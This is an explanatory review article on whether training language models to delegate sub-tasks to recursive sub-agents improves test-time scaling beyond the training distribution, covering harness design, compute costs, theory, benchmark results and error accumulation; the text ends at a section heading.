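# Test-time scaling by divide-and-conquer: does teaching a model to delegate help beyond its training distribution?

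## What does it mean to teach a model to delegate?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Test-time scaling means getting better answers by using more computation on each question, without changing the weights. Usually, the model reasons for longer before it answers. It can also delegate, which means splitting the problem, handing each part to a new model instance, and combining the results. Many systems have a model delegate without training it to do so. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups began training models to delegate, and one proposed that what such a model learns carries over to problems harder than those in its training.

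### Tokens, windows and rewards

Models read and write text as tokens, fragments that average about four characters of English. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including its own output. Anthropic likens the window to a "working memory" in its documentation, and its model *Claude Fable 5* has a window of one million tokens. Research on delegation often uses much smaller windows. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, the source of the proposal about harder problems, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained their models with windows of 8,000 to 40,000 tokens.

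A larger context window helps only up to a point, because a model's accuracy and recall fall as the window fills with text. Anthropic's documentation calls this context rot. On *Oolong*, a set of questions about long texts, most of the models that Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested scored below 50% once the input reached 128,000 tokens. Newer models may well do better, but Anthropic's 2026 documentation still warns of the effect.

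Reasoning for longer usually means chain-of-thought: the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. We can call this single-pass reasoning, because every step stays in one growing context. Developers strengthen it with reinforcement learning from task rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can be very crude. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a solution to a maths problem 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. This kind of training doesn't require showing the model how to reach the answer, which is convenient for teaching delegation because expert examples of how to split a hard problem are scarce and expensive.

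### Counting spells

Divide-and-conquer is an old idea from computer programming in which you split a problem into smaller ones, solve those, and combine the solutions. Part of *Oolong* uses transcripts from a live Dungeons & Dragons show, and one of its questions is "How many spells were cast across all episodes?" An episode averages 55,000 tokens, so three episodes are about 165,000. A model working in a single pass has to read all of that while keeping a running tally.

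With delegation, the instance that received the question (the root agent) gives each episode to a separate sub-agent and requests a count. If the sub-agents return 14, 9 and 21, the root agent adds them and answers 44. No instance reads more than one episode. Each sub-agent receives only its own sub-task and none of its parent's history, which is called context isolation.

If a single episode is still too long, a sub-agent could cut it in half and launch two sub-agents of its own. An agent whose sub-agents can launch their own sub-agents is a recursive agent. All the instances launched for one task form an execution tree. If all three sub-agents split their episodes, the tree has one root, three children and six grandchildren. Its recursion depth, the number of levels below the root, is two.

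Delegating is harder than this addition example suggests. Another *Oolong* question asks how many characters cast a particular spell across all episodes. The same three sub-agents could each return a correct count and the total would still be wrong, because a character who cast the spell in episodes one and three would count twice. The root agent needs the characters' names so that it can remove duplicates. Where the text is cut also matters. Players sometimes undo a dice roll and make it again, and Bertsch and colleagues treat the two as a single roll. If the cut falls between the roll and the correction, neither sub-agent has enough text to count it correctly. Teaching a model to delegate therefore means teaching it where to cut, what to request and in what form, how to combine the replies, and when splitting isn't worth the trouble.

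### The loop of a Recursive Language Model

Delegation needs a harness, the software around a model that runs its code, stores its data and launches sub-agents. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one such harness, and Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) uses a closely related one.

A Recursive Language Model, or RLM, keeps the user's prompt out of the context window. The harness opens a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. The root agent receives only a few facts about the variable, such as its length, a short prefix and how to get at the rest. It then writes code, and the harness runs it. That code can slice the prompt and call a model on each slice. For the spell count, the root agent might write something like this:

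```python
episodes = context.split(marker)
counts = []
for episode in episodes:
    reply = llm_query("How many spells are cast here? "
                      "Answer with a number only.\n" + episode)
    counts.append(int(reply))
Final = sum(counts)
```

Here `context` holds the transcript, `marker` is the text that separates the episodes, and `llm_query` sends its argument to a new model instance. The replies go into a Python list and never enter the root agent's context. If the code prints anything, the root agent receives a shortened version and can write more code. The loop ends when the code sets the variable `Final`, and the harness returns that variable's contents as the answer.

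The shortening lets the root agent take more turns. If its window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, the agent has room for *K*/*c* turns, and in each it can launch as many calls as a loop will make. With a window of 272,000 tokens (GPT-5's) and, say, 2,000 tokens a turn, that is 136 turns. A loop over twenty-four episodes needs no more code than a loop over three. In many other harnesses, the model has to write out each request to a sub-agent, so its output length limits how much it can delegate. An RLM's answer can also be longer than the model's output limit, because the code assembles it in a variable.

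By default, Zhang and colleagues stop at recursion depth one, where the sub-agents are plain model calls with no Python session of their own. When GPT-5 was the root agent, they sent the sub-tasks to the cheaper GPT-5-mini. RAO instead uses the same weights at every node of the tree, and its sub-agents can run at the same time.

### A harness is not a trained model

Nothing in that loop changes the model's weights. Any model that can write code can be used in it, but some use it much better than others. Zhang and colleagues wrote their instructions for GPT-5. When they gave the same ones to Qwen3-Coder, a large open model built for programming, it made thousands of calls on basic tasks until they added a warning about the cost. The much smaller Qwen3-8B struggled because it wasn't good enough at coding.

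They then trained the small model on 1,000 filtered records of the large one working inside the harness. The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, runs in the same harness with different weights. They trained it only on the root agent's part, on the theory that answering a sub-question is ordinary work for a language model and the hard thing to learn is running the session. RAO instead applies reinforcement learning to the root agent and sub-agents together. Gandhi and colleagues base this on the general principle that developers should train models to use the software that will surround them, as well as design that software around the models.

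The distinction is harder to draw with commercial models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes runs in which Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 chose on their own to launch sub-agents under natural prompts. Anthropic may have trained them to do this. Gandhi and colleagues' table of existing systems has question marks in the reinforcement learning column for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. An off-the-shelf frontier model is therefore a poor stand-in for a model that has never learned to delegate.

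### The four systems a fair test would compare

If a trained recursive agent beats a single agent (the same model with tools but no ability to launch sub-agents), the harness alone might explain the gain. Training might also have made the model better at the task itself, with delegation adding little. Separating these explanations requires comparing four systems: an untrained model working alone, the same untrained model with sub-agents, a model trained to work alone, and a model trained to delegate. "Untrained" here means not trained on the task in question, since all of these models have had general training.

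Gandhi and colleagues compare only the two trained systems in their main experiments. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares all four on TextCraft-Synth, a text game from the RAO work in which an agent crafts an item from recipes whose ingredients may themselves need crafting. Liang and colleagues report a similar set of results for competition mathematics. Their model writes a list of sub-problems and then solves them all in one context. This is divide-and-conquer without delegation, but the results are still relevant to whether a model has to learn to split problems.

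| Average success (%) | Crafting, Qwen3-4B (Lyu and colleagues) | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B (Liang and colleagues) | Maths, Qwen3-4B (Liang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no splitting | 23.1 | 5.6 | 42.7 |
| Untrained, splitting | 26.4 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| Trained, no splitting | 29.0–33.1 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| Trained, splitting | 68.9 | 10.4 | 46.1 |

Delegating adds about three points to an untrained model's score in the crafting game but lowers its score in mathematics, almost to zero for the weaker model. In the crafting game, training a single agent adds between six and ten points. If the two effects added up, a model trained to delegate would score about 36%. It scores 69%, so most of its gain comes from combining training with delegation.

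Part of the gain in the table probably comes from a difference in step budgets. Lyu and colleagues limited each agent to 20 steps, so a tree of agents gets 20 steps per agent, while a single agent seems to get only 20 in all. Their trained single agents solved none of the hard crafting problems. Gandhi and colleagues allowed their single agent 20,000 steps at evaluation, and it solved 20% of the problems they classed as hard. The gains in mathematics are more modest. For Qwen3-4B, the trained splitter leads the trained non-splitter by 8.6 points but leads the untrained model by only 3.4, because ordinary training had made the model worse.

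An experiment can also hold the model fixed and vary only delegation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports 1,200 runs with six models on document-review tasks. The prompts differed in one instruction, which either required or forbade sub-agents. The models covered more of the material when they had to delegate. This is evidence about delegating, but it can't show what training a model to delegate adds.

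### Three ways to go beyond training

"Beyond the training distribution" covers problems that differ systematically from those in training, and they can differ in at least three ways.

The input can be longer than in training. Gandhi and colleagues trained on *Oolong* transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens and tested on transcripts averaging as much as 175,000. Their training transcripts already overflowed the 32,000-token context window they trained with, so coping with overflow was part of the training, not something new in the test. In the spell count, a longer transcript adds more passes through the same loop, and each sub-agent still gets a piece of familiar size.

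The problem can be deeper, with more layers of steps that depend on one another. In the crafting game, the RAO models were trained on items that take four to six layers of recipes and then tested on items that take seven to nine. Problem depth is separate from recursion depth, which is the number of levels of sub-agents. A single agent can work through nine layers of recipes without launching a sub-agent, and on *Oolong* nearly all of the recursive agent's successful runs used one level of sub-agents.

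The task can also be of a different kind, as when a model that learned to delegate in a crafting game has to do research on the web. The ways of splitting up tasks that it learned in the game may be useless there, and it would need a more general sense of how to divide a task. Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain and left transfer between domains to future work.

### The hypothesis in dispute

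Gandhi and colleagues' trained recursive agent solved 88% of the hard crafting problems, while the single agent solved 20%. The recursive agent also kept its lead on transcripts longer than any in its training. Gandhi and colleagues hypothesise that it scales better at test time because training taught the model "a divide-and-conquer strategy that naturally transfers to harder problems". Their evidence for this transfer comes from deeper or longer problems, so applying the claim to other kinds of task would extend it.

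A high score on hard problems isn't enough to support this claim, because it could have causes other than training in delegation. The harness could explain the score if an untrained model did as well in it, and the extra computation could explain it if a single agent did as well with the same amount. If the trained model's lead vanished as problems grew deeper, that would mean the strategy doesn't transfer very far.

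Another possibility is that training mostly makes the sub-agents more reliable. If a problem needs 20 sub-tasks to all succeed and errors are independent, a model with 90% reliability per sub-task solves the problem 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). Raising that reliability to 99% increases the success rate to 82%. A model could therefore improve that much on hard problems without learning anything new about how to divide them.

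## How does delegation differ from thinking longer in one pass?

A model can use extra computation to extend its chain of thought, attempt the same question many times, or delegate parts of the question. All three are forms of test-time scaling, but they have different limits.

| | Longer chain of thought | Many independent attempts | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | One context | The number of samples | The execution tree |
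| What can run at once | Nothing, because each step needs the one before | Every attempt | Sub-tasks that don't need each other's results |
| What limits it | The context window, and accuracy that falls as the window fills | The chance that an attempt succeeds, and the means of picking it out | How cleanly the problem splits, and what gets lost in requests and replies |

Researchers usually call the first two sequential and parallel scaling, and *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) treats them as complementary. A longer chain lets the model check its work and correct mistakes, and each step can use all the earlier ones. But lengthening the chain eventually stops helping. On questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that extra reasoning could even lower performance.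 Asking a model to improve on its last answer often fails too. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models commonly get stuck repeating earlier answers.

Independent attempts avoid that problem because each is made without access to the others. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 10%, 32 attempts give a 97% chance. But the right answer still has to be identified. For some problems, a program can check each answer. Otherwise, the usual method is to choose the most common answer. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one 10%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

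Whether one long chain of thought or several parallel attempts works better depends on the task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites studies, in mathematics and other areas, in which a single chain past a certain length does worse than parallel attempts on the same budget. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a single chain did better on tasks that require many steps in a fixed order. Taking the majority vote of several short answers from the model Gemma 3 at each turn helped slightly, but a chain of thought using the same number of tokens helped far more. Neither method reliably improves agents. In one study that *How Much Can Language Models Gain* cites, higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

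With delegation, the total amount of reasoning can far exceed the context window while each context stays short, but each instance has less information. A model working in one context can look back at a detail that turns out to matter, whereas a root agent that delegated counting spells has to delegate again if it later needs the characters' names.

### The cost of rereading

A model remembers nothing between one step of an agent's work and the next, so the harness sends it the whole history each time. If every step adds *t* tokens, step *k* processes *kt* tokens, and *n* steps process

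*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If a model reprocesses its whole history at each of 240 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens, it processes about 14.5 million tokens in total. The final history is only 120,000 tokens long, so the model processes each token about 120 times on average.

Now divide the steps evenly among *m* sub-agents. Each takes *n*/*m* steps, and together they process

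*t*·*n*(*n*/*m* + 1)/2.

Twelve sub-agents that each take 20 steps and process 105,000 tokens process 1.26 million tokens in all. The root agent also writes the requests and reads the replies. If that takes 14 steps of the same size, it adds about 50,000 tokens, for a total of 1.3 million. Delegation therefore reduces the tokens processed roughly elevenfold.

An uneven split saves much less. If one sub-agent takes half of the 240 steps, the sub-agents' total rises to about 4 million. Delegation can also create extra work, but each of the twelve sub-agents could take 68 steps instead of 20 before their total matched the single agent's.

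Caching reduces the saving. A server can keep the intermediate results for tokens it has already processed in a KV cache and compute only the new ones. With a perfect cache, the single-agent and sub-agent approaches each compute about 120,000 new tokens, so the saving disappears by that measure. In Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, a perfect cache would have supplied nearly all of the single agent's input.

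Even with caching, delegation can still save money and computation. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the single agent's bill in the example equals that of 1.55 million full-price tokens, about six times the delegating system's 0.25 million. The model must also relate each new token to everything in its context, a computation called attention, which takes longer as the context grows. The average context is about 60,000 tokens for the single agent and 5,000 for a sub-agent, so delegation reduces this part of the work about twelvefold. To get the full benefit, the server has to store a parent's cache while its sub-agents work and restore it afterwards.

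### The longest branch sets the waiting time

The total number of tokens determines the cost, but the user waits only for the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measures the length of this chain in "critical steps". It divides a run into stages, adds the main agent's steps in each stage to those of the slowest sub-agent working in parallel, and sums the results over all stages.

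In the example, the root agent launches twelve sub-agents in one step, waits 20 steps for them and combines the results in one more. That makes 22 critical steps, compared with 240 for one agent working alone. If one sub-agent needs 120 steps, the total is 122, and dividing the remaining work among more sub-agents doesn't reduce it. If each sub-task depends on the previous one's result, the sub-agents have to run one after another, and the total is 253, slightly worse than working alone.

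Gandhi and colleagues tested tasks close to both extremes. In the crafting game, their recursive agent ran 84% of its delegations concurrently and, on hard problems that both systems solved, finished 2.5 times as fast as the single agent. On web-research questions, where most searches depended on earlier ones, it ran only 1.6% concurrently and took 18 times as long as the single agent.

The number of sub-agents running at once is a poor measure of speed. When *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as managers of sub-agents, Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A common measure of speedup divides the total work by the critical steps, and *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) warns that redundant sub-agents can inflate it. For example, launching every sub-agent twice would nearly double the ratio without producing the answer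 any sooner.

### A theorem about context size

The savings so far are a matter of degree, but Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove a more fundamental difference in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. They study a language model with two extra operations. A *call* pauses the current context and opens a new one for a sub-task, and a *return* closes that context and passes only its answer back. Sub-tasks can make calls of their own. Paused contexts are stored outside the model's window, so the window only has to fit the longest active context.

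Suppose the longest context a recursive model uses has *S* tokens, where *S* is at least the length of the input. Yang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, such a model can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in 2<sup>*S*</sup> steps. Ordinary chain-of-thought keeps every step in one context, so it would need a context of about 2<sup>*S*</sup> tokens to follow the same computation.

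The proof uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which changes at most one cell of its memory at each step. To find the machine's state after step *i*, the recursive model calls itself to find the machine's state and the symbol it was reading after step *i* − 1, then looks up the rule for the next step. Each of those calls works backwards in the same way until it reaches the start. A context needs to hold only the input, the step number and a few short answers. For a million steps, the step number takes only 20 binary digits, while a chain of thought would have to write out every step.

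Instead of delegating, a model can stay within one sequence by periodically summarising its reasoning and deleting the original. But everything it still needs then has to fit into *S* tokens, whereas a recursive model can leave information in its paused contexts. Yang and colleagues prove that no method confined to one sequence can do more than summarising, which solves the problems that a computer can solve with about *S* cells of memory. Theorists widely believe that this is a smaller class than the problems solvable in 2<sup>*S*</sup> steps, and recursion's advantage over summarising depends on their being right.

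The advantage also needs deep recursion, because a recursive model with a fixed limit on its number of levels can do no more than a summarising one. This result may not apply to the Recursive Language Models of Zhang and colleagues, even though they stop at depth one by default. The proof assumes that any program around the model also has limited memory, whereas their harness can hold a prompt of any length in a Python variable.

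The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to think that training would find them, or that a model trained on small problems would split large ones correctly. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and no mistakes. If a computation takes a million calls and each has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of an error-free run is about 37%.

This way of solving problems is also impractical. The calls repeat one another's work so often that the proof's bound on their number grows as 4<sup>*T*</sup> for a computation of *T* steps, and 4<sup>20</sup> is already more than a trillion. Storing and reusing answers would greatly reduce the number of calls, but the basic recursive model doesn't do that. The theorem also requires the input to fit into the context, so it can't explain success on documents longer than the window.

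### A small model on satisfiability puzzles

Yang and colleagues also trained a model to reason recursively. They chose satisfiability puzzles, which list conditions on yes-or-no choices and ask whether any set of choices meets them all. In one example, scientists decide whether to join a project, and four of the conditions concern Alice and Carol:

- Alice joins or Carol stays out.
- Alice stays out or Carol joins.
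- At least one of them joins.
- At least one of them stays out.

The model first makes a call to examine the case where Alice joins. The second condition then requires Carol to join, which breaks the fourth condition, so the call returns "No". The model next turns to the case where Alice stays out. The first condition then keeps Carol out too, which breaks the third. Both cases fail, so the puzzle has no solution.

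The puzzles came from *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which turned logical formulas into short stories. Yang and colleagues ran a standard backtracking algorithm on them and recorded each branch as a call and each dead end as a return. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion weights, to imitate these records. The model therefore learned the researchers' way of splitting the puzzles and did not have to discover its own. Each call also included the full original puzzle, so context isolation was only partial.

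Training used easy puzzles (4 to 19 conditions) and medium ones (20 to 30). The test had 100 new puzzles at each level, including hard ones with 31 to 50 conditions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive 3B model (Yang and colleagues) | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| *Comparison models in Yang and colleagues* | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
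| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| *Stronger models in Wei and colleagues* | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.1 | 70.7 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 84.3 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.5 | 88.6 | 77.5 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 92.6 | 78.0 |

Yang and colleagues wrote in the conference abstract of *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that their model "significantly outperforms frontier LLMs". That holds for the four models they chose, but on hard puzzles, three models that Wei and colleagues had already tested in 2025 scored 8 to 14 points higher. The recursive model's results on easy and medium puzzles are still impressive for its size.

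The model's score of 64% on hard puzzles is evidence of some transfer, since it had never trained on any. With 100 puzzles, the margin of error is about nine points, so 64% is probably better than guessing. But if the model guessed whenever its search failed, it solved only 28% of the hard puzzles, compared with 90% of the medium ones. The comparison models had no special training on these puzzles, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of recursion from the benefit of studying a good algorithm.

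A second experiment comes closer to doing that. Yang and colleagues trained three tiny, same-sized models to prove who wins from a given position in 4×4 Go. All three learned from the same proofs, but in different formats. The chain-of-thought model saw each proof as one long chain, the summarising model saw a chain that replaced finished parts with their results, and the recursive model saw a version with calls and returns. They trained on the shorter proofs and were tested on the longest, which were about ten times as long on average. The recursive model reproduced 38.5% of these longest proofs in full, the summarising model 5.6% and the chain-of-thought model 1.0%.

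This is good evidence that the recursive format helps with longer problems, although the test was lenient. The models predicted each token from the correct preceding text, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. The gap was smaller when the models had to run the search themselves on positions similar to those in training. The recursive model produced a valid proof with the right winner in 96.9% of runs, compared with 90.6% for summarising and 81.6% for chain-of-thought.

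### Splitting without separate contexts

Liang and colleagues' mathematics model solves all its sub-problems in one context, so neither context isolation nor parallel sub-agents can explain any gain.

Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary training prepares models badly for splitting problems into parts, because it consists largely of step-by-step solutions. Most of the models they tested did worse on competition problems when told to divide them first. Extra attempts don't close the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker of the two models they went on to train. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it found a correct answer to 24.1% by ordinary reasoning and 9.2% by splitting. Extra attempts nearly close the gap for Qwen3-4B, which scored 72.1% by ordinary reasoning and 71.9% by splitting.

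The remedy is to train the model with reinforcement learning both to divide problems and to solve them. For each training problem, the model writes four alternative lists, each with at least three sub-problems. It then writes eight solutions for each list, working through the sub-problems before the original problem. A solution gets a reward if its final answer is correct. A list gets no reward if it is unreadable or too short, or if all eight of its solutions fail when another list for the same problem led to a correct one.

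Liang and colleagues reward the final answer without checking the answers to the sub-problems. They reason that correct sub-problem answers make a correct final answer more likely, so the reward should improve both. They also had to require at least three sub-problems. Without that minimum, the model gradually stopped writing useful sub-problems and went back to solving problems directly.

They compared the result with reinforcement learning on ordinary chain-of-thought, using four sets of competition problems. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts.

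| Training of the model | One attempt: chain-of-thought | One attempt: splitting | 32 attempts: chain-of-thought | 32 attempts: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 10.4 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 46.1 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest problems and longer answers | 49.9 | 51.3 | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after first imitating a larger model | 52.2 | 53.5 | 79.7 | 82.1 |

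Liang and colleagues highlight the gains in the second row, 8.6 and 6.3 points, in the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026. The 8.6-point gain depends on a baseline that ordinary training had weakened, most of all on the 2024 AIME competition, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 45.9%. In the last two rows the baseline is much stronger, and splitting leads by only 1.3 or 1.4 points on a single attempt, but by 4.7 and 2.4 points with 32 attempts.

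Splitting seems to help more by varying the attempts than by making each one more reliable. Another test supports this. With a fixed budget of 1,024 solutions per problem, the model found more correct answers when it wrote many lists and tried each a few times than when it wrote few lists and tried each many times.

It is also unclear how closely the trained model follows its own lists. In the run on the hardest problems, only 42.6% of its solutions explicitly worked through every numbered sub-problem. When Liang and colleagues rewarded only solutions that did, the share rose to 92.1%, but accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. In a separate experiment, training with the splitting method on difficult problems improved the model's ordinary chain-of-thought performance by more than 10%, even though the model split nothing at test time. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety the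 lists add to training rather than from solving problems in parts.

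## Why might a learned way of splitting problems carry over to harder ones?

The argument that delegation transfers to harder problems uses mathematical induction. Suppose a model can solve the smallest problems of some kind directly, split a larger one into smaller ones of the same kind, and combine their answers. Then it can solve problems one level above the smallest, which lets it solve problems two levels above, and so on without limit. Similarly, anyone who can add two digits and carry a one can add numbers of any length, because a longer sum only has more columns. A harder problem adds levels to the execution tree, but every instance in the tree still does a job that the model learned in training.

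The argument rests on four premises:

- The pieces stay familiar. An instance working on part of a huge problem gets a sub-task much like those in training.
- The split is correct, so solving the sub-tasks is enough to solve the problem.
- The model combines answers reliably, even when there are more of them than in training.
- Errors don't accumulate as the tree grows.

Some tasks, whatever their size, are hard to solve by combining answers about separate parts. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) found that dividing a long text worked at least as well as the best single pass on every task except character inference. In that task, clues in different parts of the text interact so heavily that the instance combining the replies needs to see nearly the whole text.

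### A network that learned to sort from arrays of two

The argument predates delegation by language models. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) applied it to a small network that runs a program one step at a time and can call subprograms. The network's internal memory resets to zero at every call, an early form of context isolation.

The network was trained to perform bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, from 100 records of correct runs on arrays of at most two numbers. In one set of records the program used loops, and in another each loop was replaced by a subprogram that calls itself. The network trained on the recursive records sorted every test array, up to a length of 90. The one trained on loops sorted 6.7% of arrays of length three and none of length eight. A third version, with only one of the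 three necessary recursive calls, sorted 23% of arrays of length three and none of length eight.

Cai and colleagues suspected that the looping networks had learned to depend on irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length. A loop carries the network's memory through every repetition, so a longer array puts that memory into states that never occurred in training. A recursive call starts with fresh memory and takes a fixed number of steps regardless of the array's length.

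Because of this, a finite set of tests can cover every situation that could arise in a call. The recursive networks for addition, quicksort, a graph-ordering task and a variant of bubble sort passed all their tests, which proves that they work on valid inputs of any size. But this kind of proof requires a short, complete list of situations, and nobody could write one for requests in English.

Recursion isn't always necessary, either. A looping network trained to add numbers of up to three digits still worked at 5,000 digits.

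### How errors add up in a large tree

Language models make mistakes even on familiar sub-tasks. Suppose every instance in a tree succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single failure spoils the final answer. If each instance above the bottom level launches two others, a tree with four levels has 15 instances and succeeds 86% of the time (0.99<sup>15</sup>). A tree with seven levels has 127 instances and succeeds 28% of the time. Each new level roughly doubles the number of instances, so the error rate per instance has to roughly halve to keep the overall success rate the same.

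One remedy is to check each result and retry when it fails. If that cuts the error rate per node to 0.01%, the 127-node tree succeeds about 99% of the time. But the check has to be very good. The figures in the table are for a check that accepts every correct result and a model that can retry as often as necessary.

| Wrong results that pass the check | Errors among accepted results | Success, 15 nodes | Success, 127 nodes |
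|---|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 1% | 86% | 28% |
| Half | 0.5% | 93% | 53% |
| One in ten | 0.1% | 98% | 88% |
| One in a hundred | 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% |

Retrying more often doesn't improve these figures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that extra retries make it less likely that a step runs out of attempts but leave the accepted results exactly as reliable as before. To guarantee that *N* steps all succeed with probability 1 − *δ*, the error rate among accepted results must be below

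1 − (1 − *δ*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

For a 95% success rate, that is 0.34% with 15 nodes and 0.04% with 127.

Retrying rejected steps can take few extra attempts. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts allowed at each step, the task succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

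Where no check exists, voting can take its place. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system gives each move to a separate agent and samples answers until one of them leads every other by *k* votes. If the model gives the right move with probability *p* and there is one competing wrong move, the vote picks the right one with probability

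1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

At *p* = 99%, the whole solution has about a 34% chance of being error-free with a lead of three votes, and a 99% chance with a lead of four. The actual system completed more than a million steps without an error.

Voting usually requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one, which is easier to achieve when each sub-task is a single move. Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance what counted as a step, and they call finding good decompositions automatically an open question. Their result is strong evidence that errors needn't accumulate once someone has correctly split the problem into tiny pieces.

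The calculation ignores a parent's ability to ask again after an odd reply, which can raise the chance of success. It also makes the optimistic assumption that a node deep in a large tree is as reliable as the same node in a small one.

### How a longer context can teach the wrong rule

*How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, gives the most direct explanation of why a node's reliability might hold up as the tree grows. The same group proved the theorem about context size, and David McAllester joined them for this paper. They set the size limit aside and ask whether hiding context changes what a model learns.

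Their examples are expressions such as

`add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4))`

where only the last digit of each result counts. The model makes a call for `sum_of_squares(2, 3)`, which makes further calls to square 2 and 3 and add the results. The squares are 4 and 9, their sum is 13, and the call returns 3. A call for `double(4)` returns 8. The root then adds 3 and 8 and answers 1.

The recursive model reads only the active frame, which consists of the current call's sub-problem, what the call has written so far, and the answers returned to it. When the root does the final addition, its frame contains the original expression, the 3 and the 8. A chain-of-thought model performs the same calls in one continuous text, so it also reads the 4, the 9 and every intermediate call. For this expression, the full text is 100 tokens long.

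The chain-of-thought model reads more text than the recursive model, but this doesn't limit what it can do. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can pick out the active frame from the full text and then apply the recursive model's rule to it. Doing so increases the number of layers and weights by at most a constant factor, whatever the task.

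This also means that chain-of-thought loses little on new problems of the same kind as those in training. The proof treats learning as a search for the shortest rule that fits every training example, a formal version of Occam's razor. If the true rule takes *b* bits to write down and the model has *n* random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the learned rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

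(*b* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*.

With 95% confidence, a 10,000-bit rule learned from a million examples has an error rate of at most 0.7%. If imitating recursion doubles the length of the rule, this limit rises to 1.4%, and doubling the number of examples brings it back to 0.7%. In the experiments, the recursive model needed fewer examples to become accurate, but the chain-of-thought model caught up once it had enough.

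The bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. A rule can fit all the training data and be shorter than the true rule, yet fail on examples from a different source. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and training covers every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings may be shorter than one that counts, and it is correct on every training string, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

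A long chain of thought offers many such shortcuts. If a number calculated early always equals the final answer in training, copying it is simpler than calculating the answer. A recursive model can't learn to copy that number if it lies outside the active frame.

Isolation also guarantees some transfer. If a model reads only the active frame and gave the right output for that frame in training, it will give the right output whenever the frame recurs, at any depth in the tree and for any original problem, because the same input produces the same output. It will therefore solve a harder problem correctly if that problem consists entirely of frames it got right in training. The guarantee doesn't cover new frames, even ones that differ from a training frame by a single digit.

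Yang and colleagues also prove when chain-of-thought must lack this protection. If the rule it learns is shorter than any rule that fits the training data using the active frame alone, the learned rule must depend on something outside the frame. Otherwise, it would give the same answers when applied to the frame alone, so it would be one of the frame-only rules it is supposed to be shorter than. A model with such a rule will solve some sub-problem correctly within a training text but get it wrong when the same sub-problem appears alone.

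The theorem does not establish how often real training data contain such shortcuts. Looking for the shortest rule is also only a rough description of how neural networks learn, so the experiments matter.

### Longer and deeper expressions

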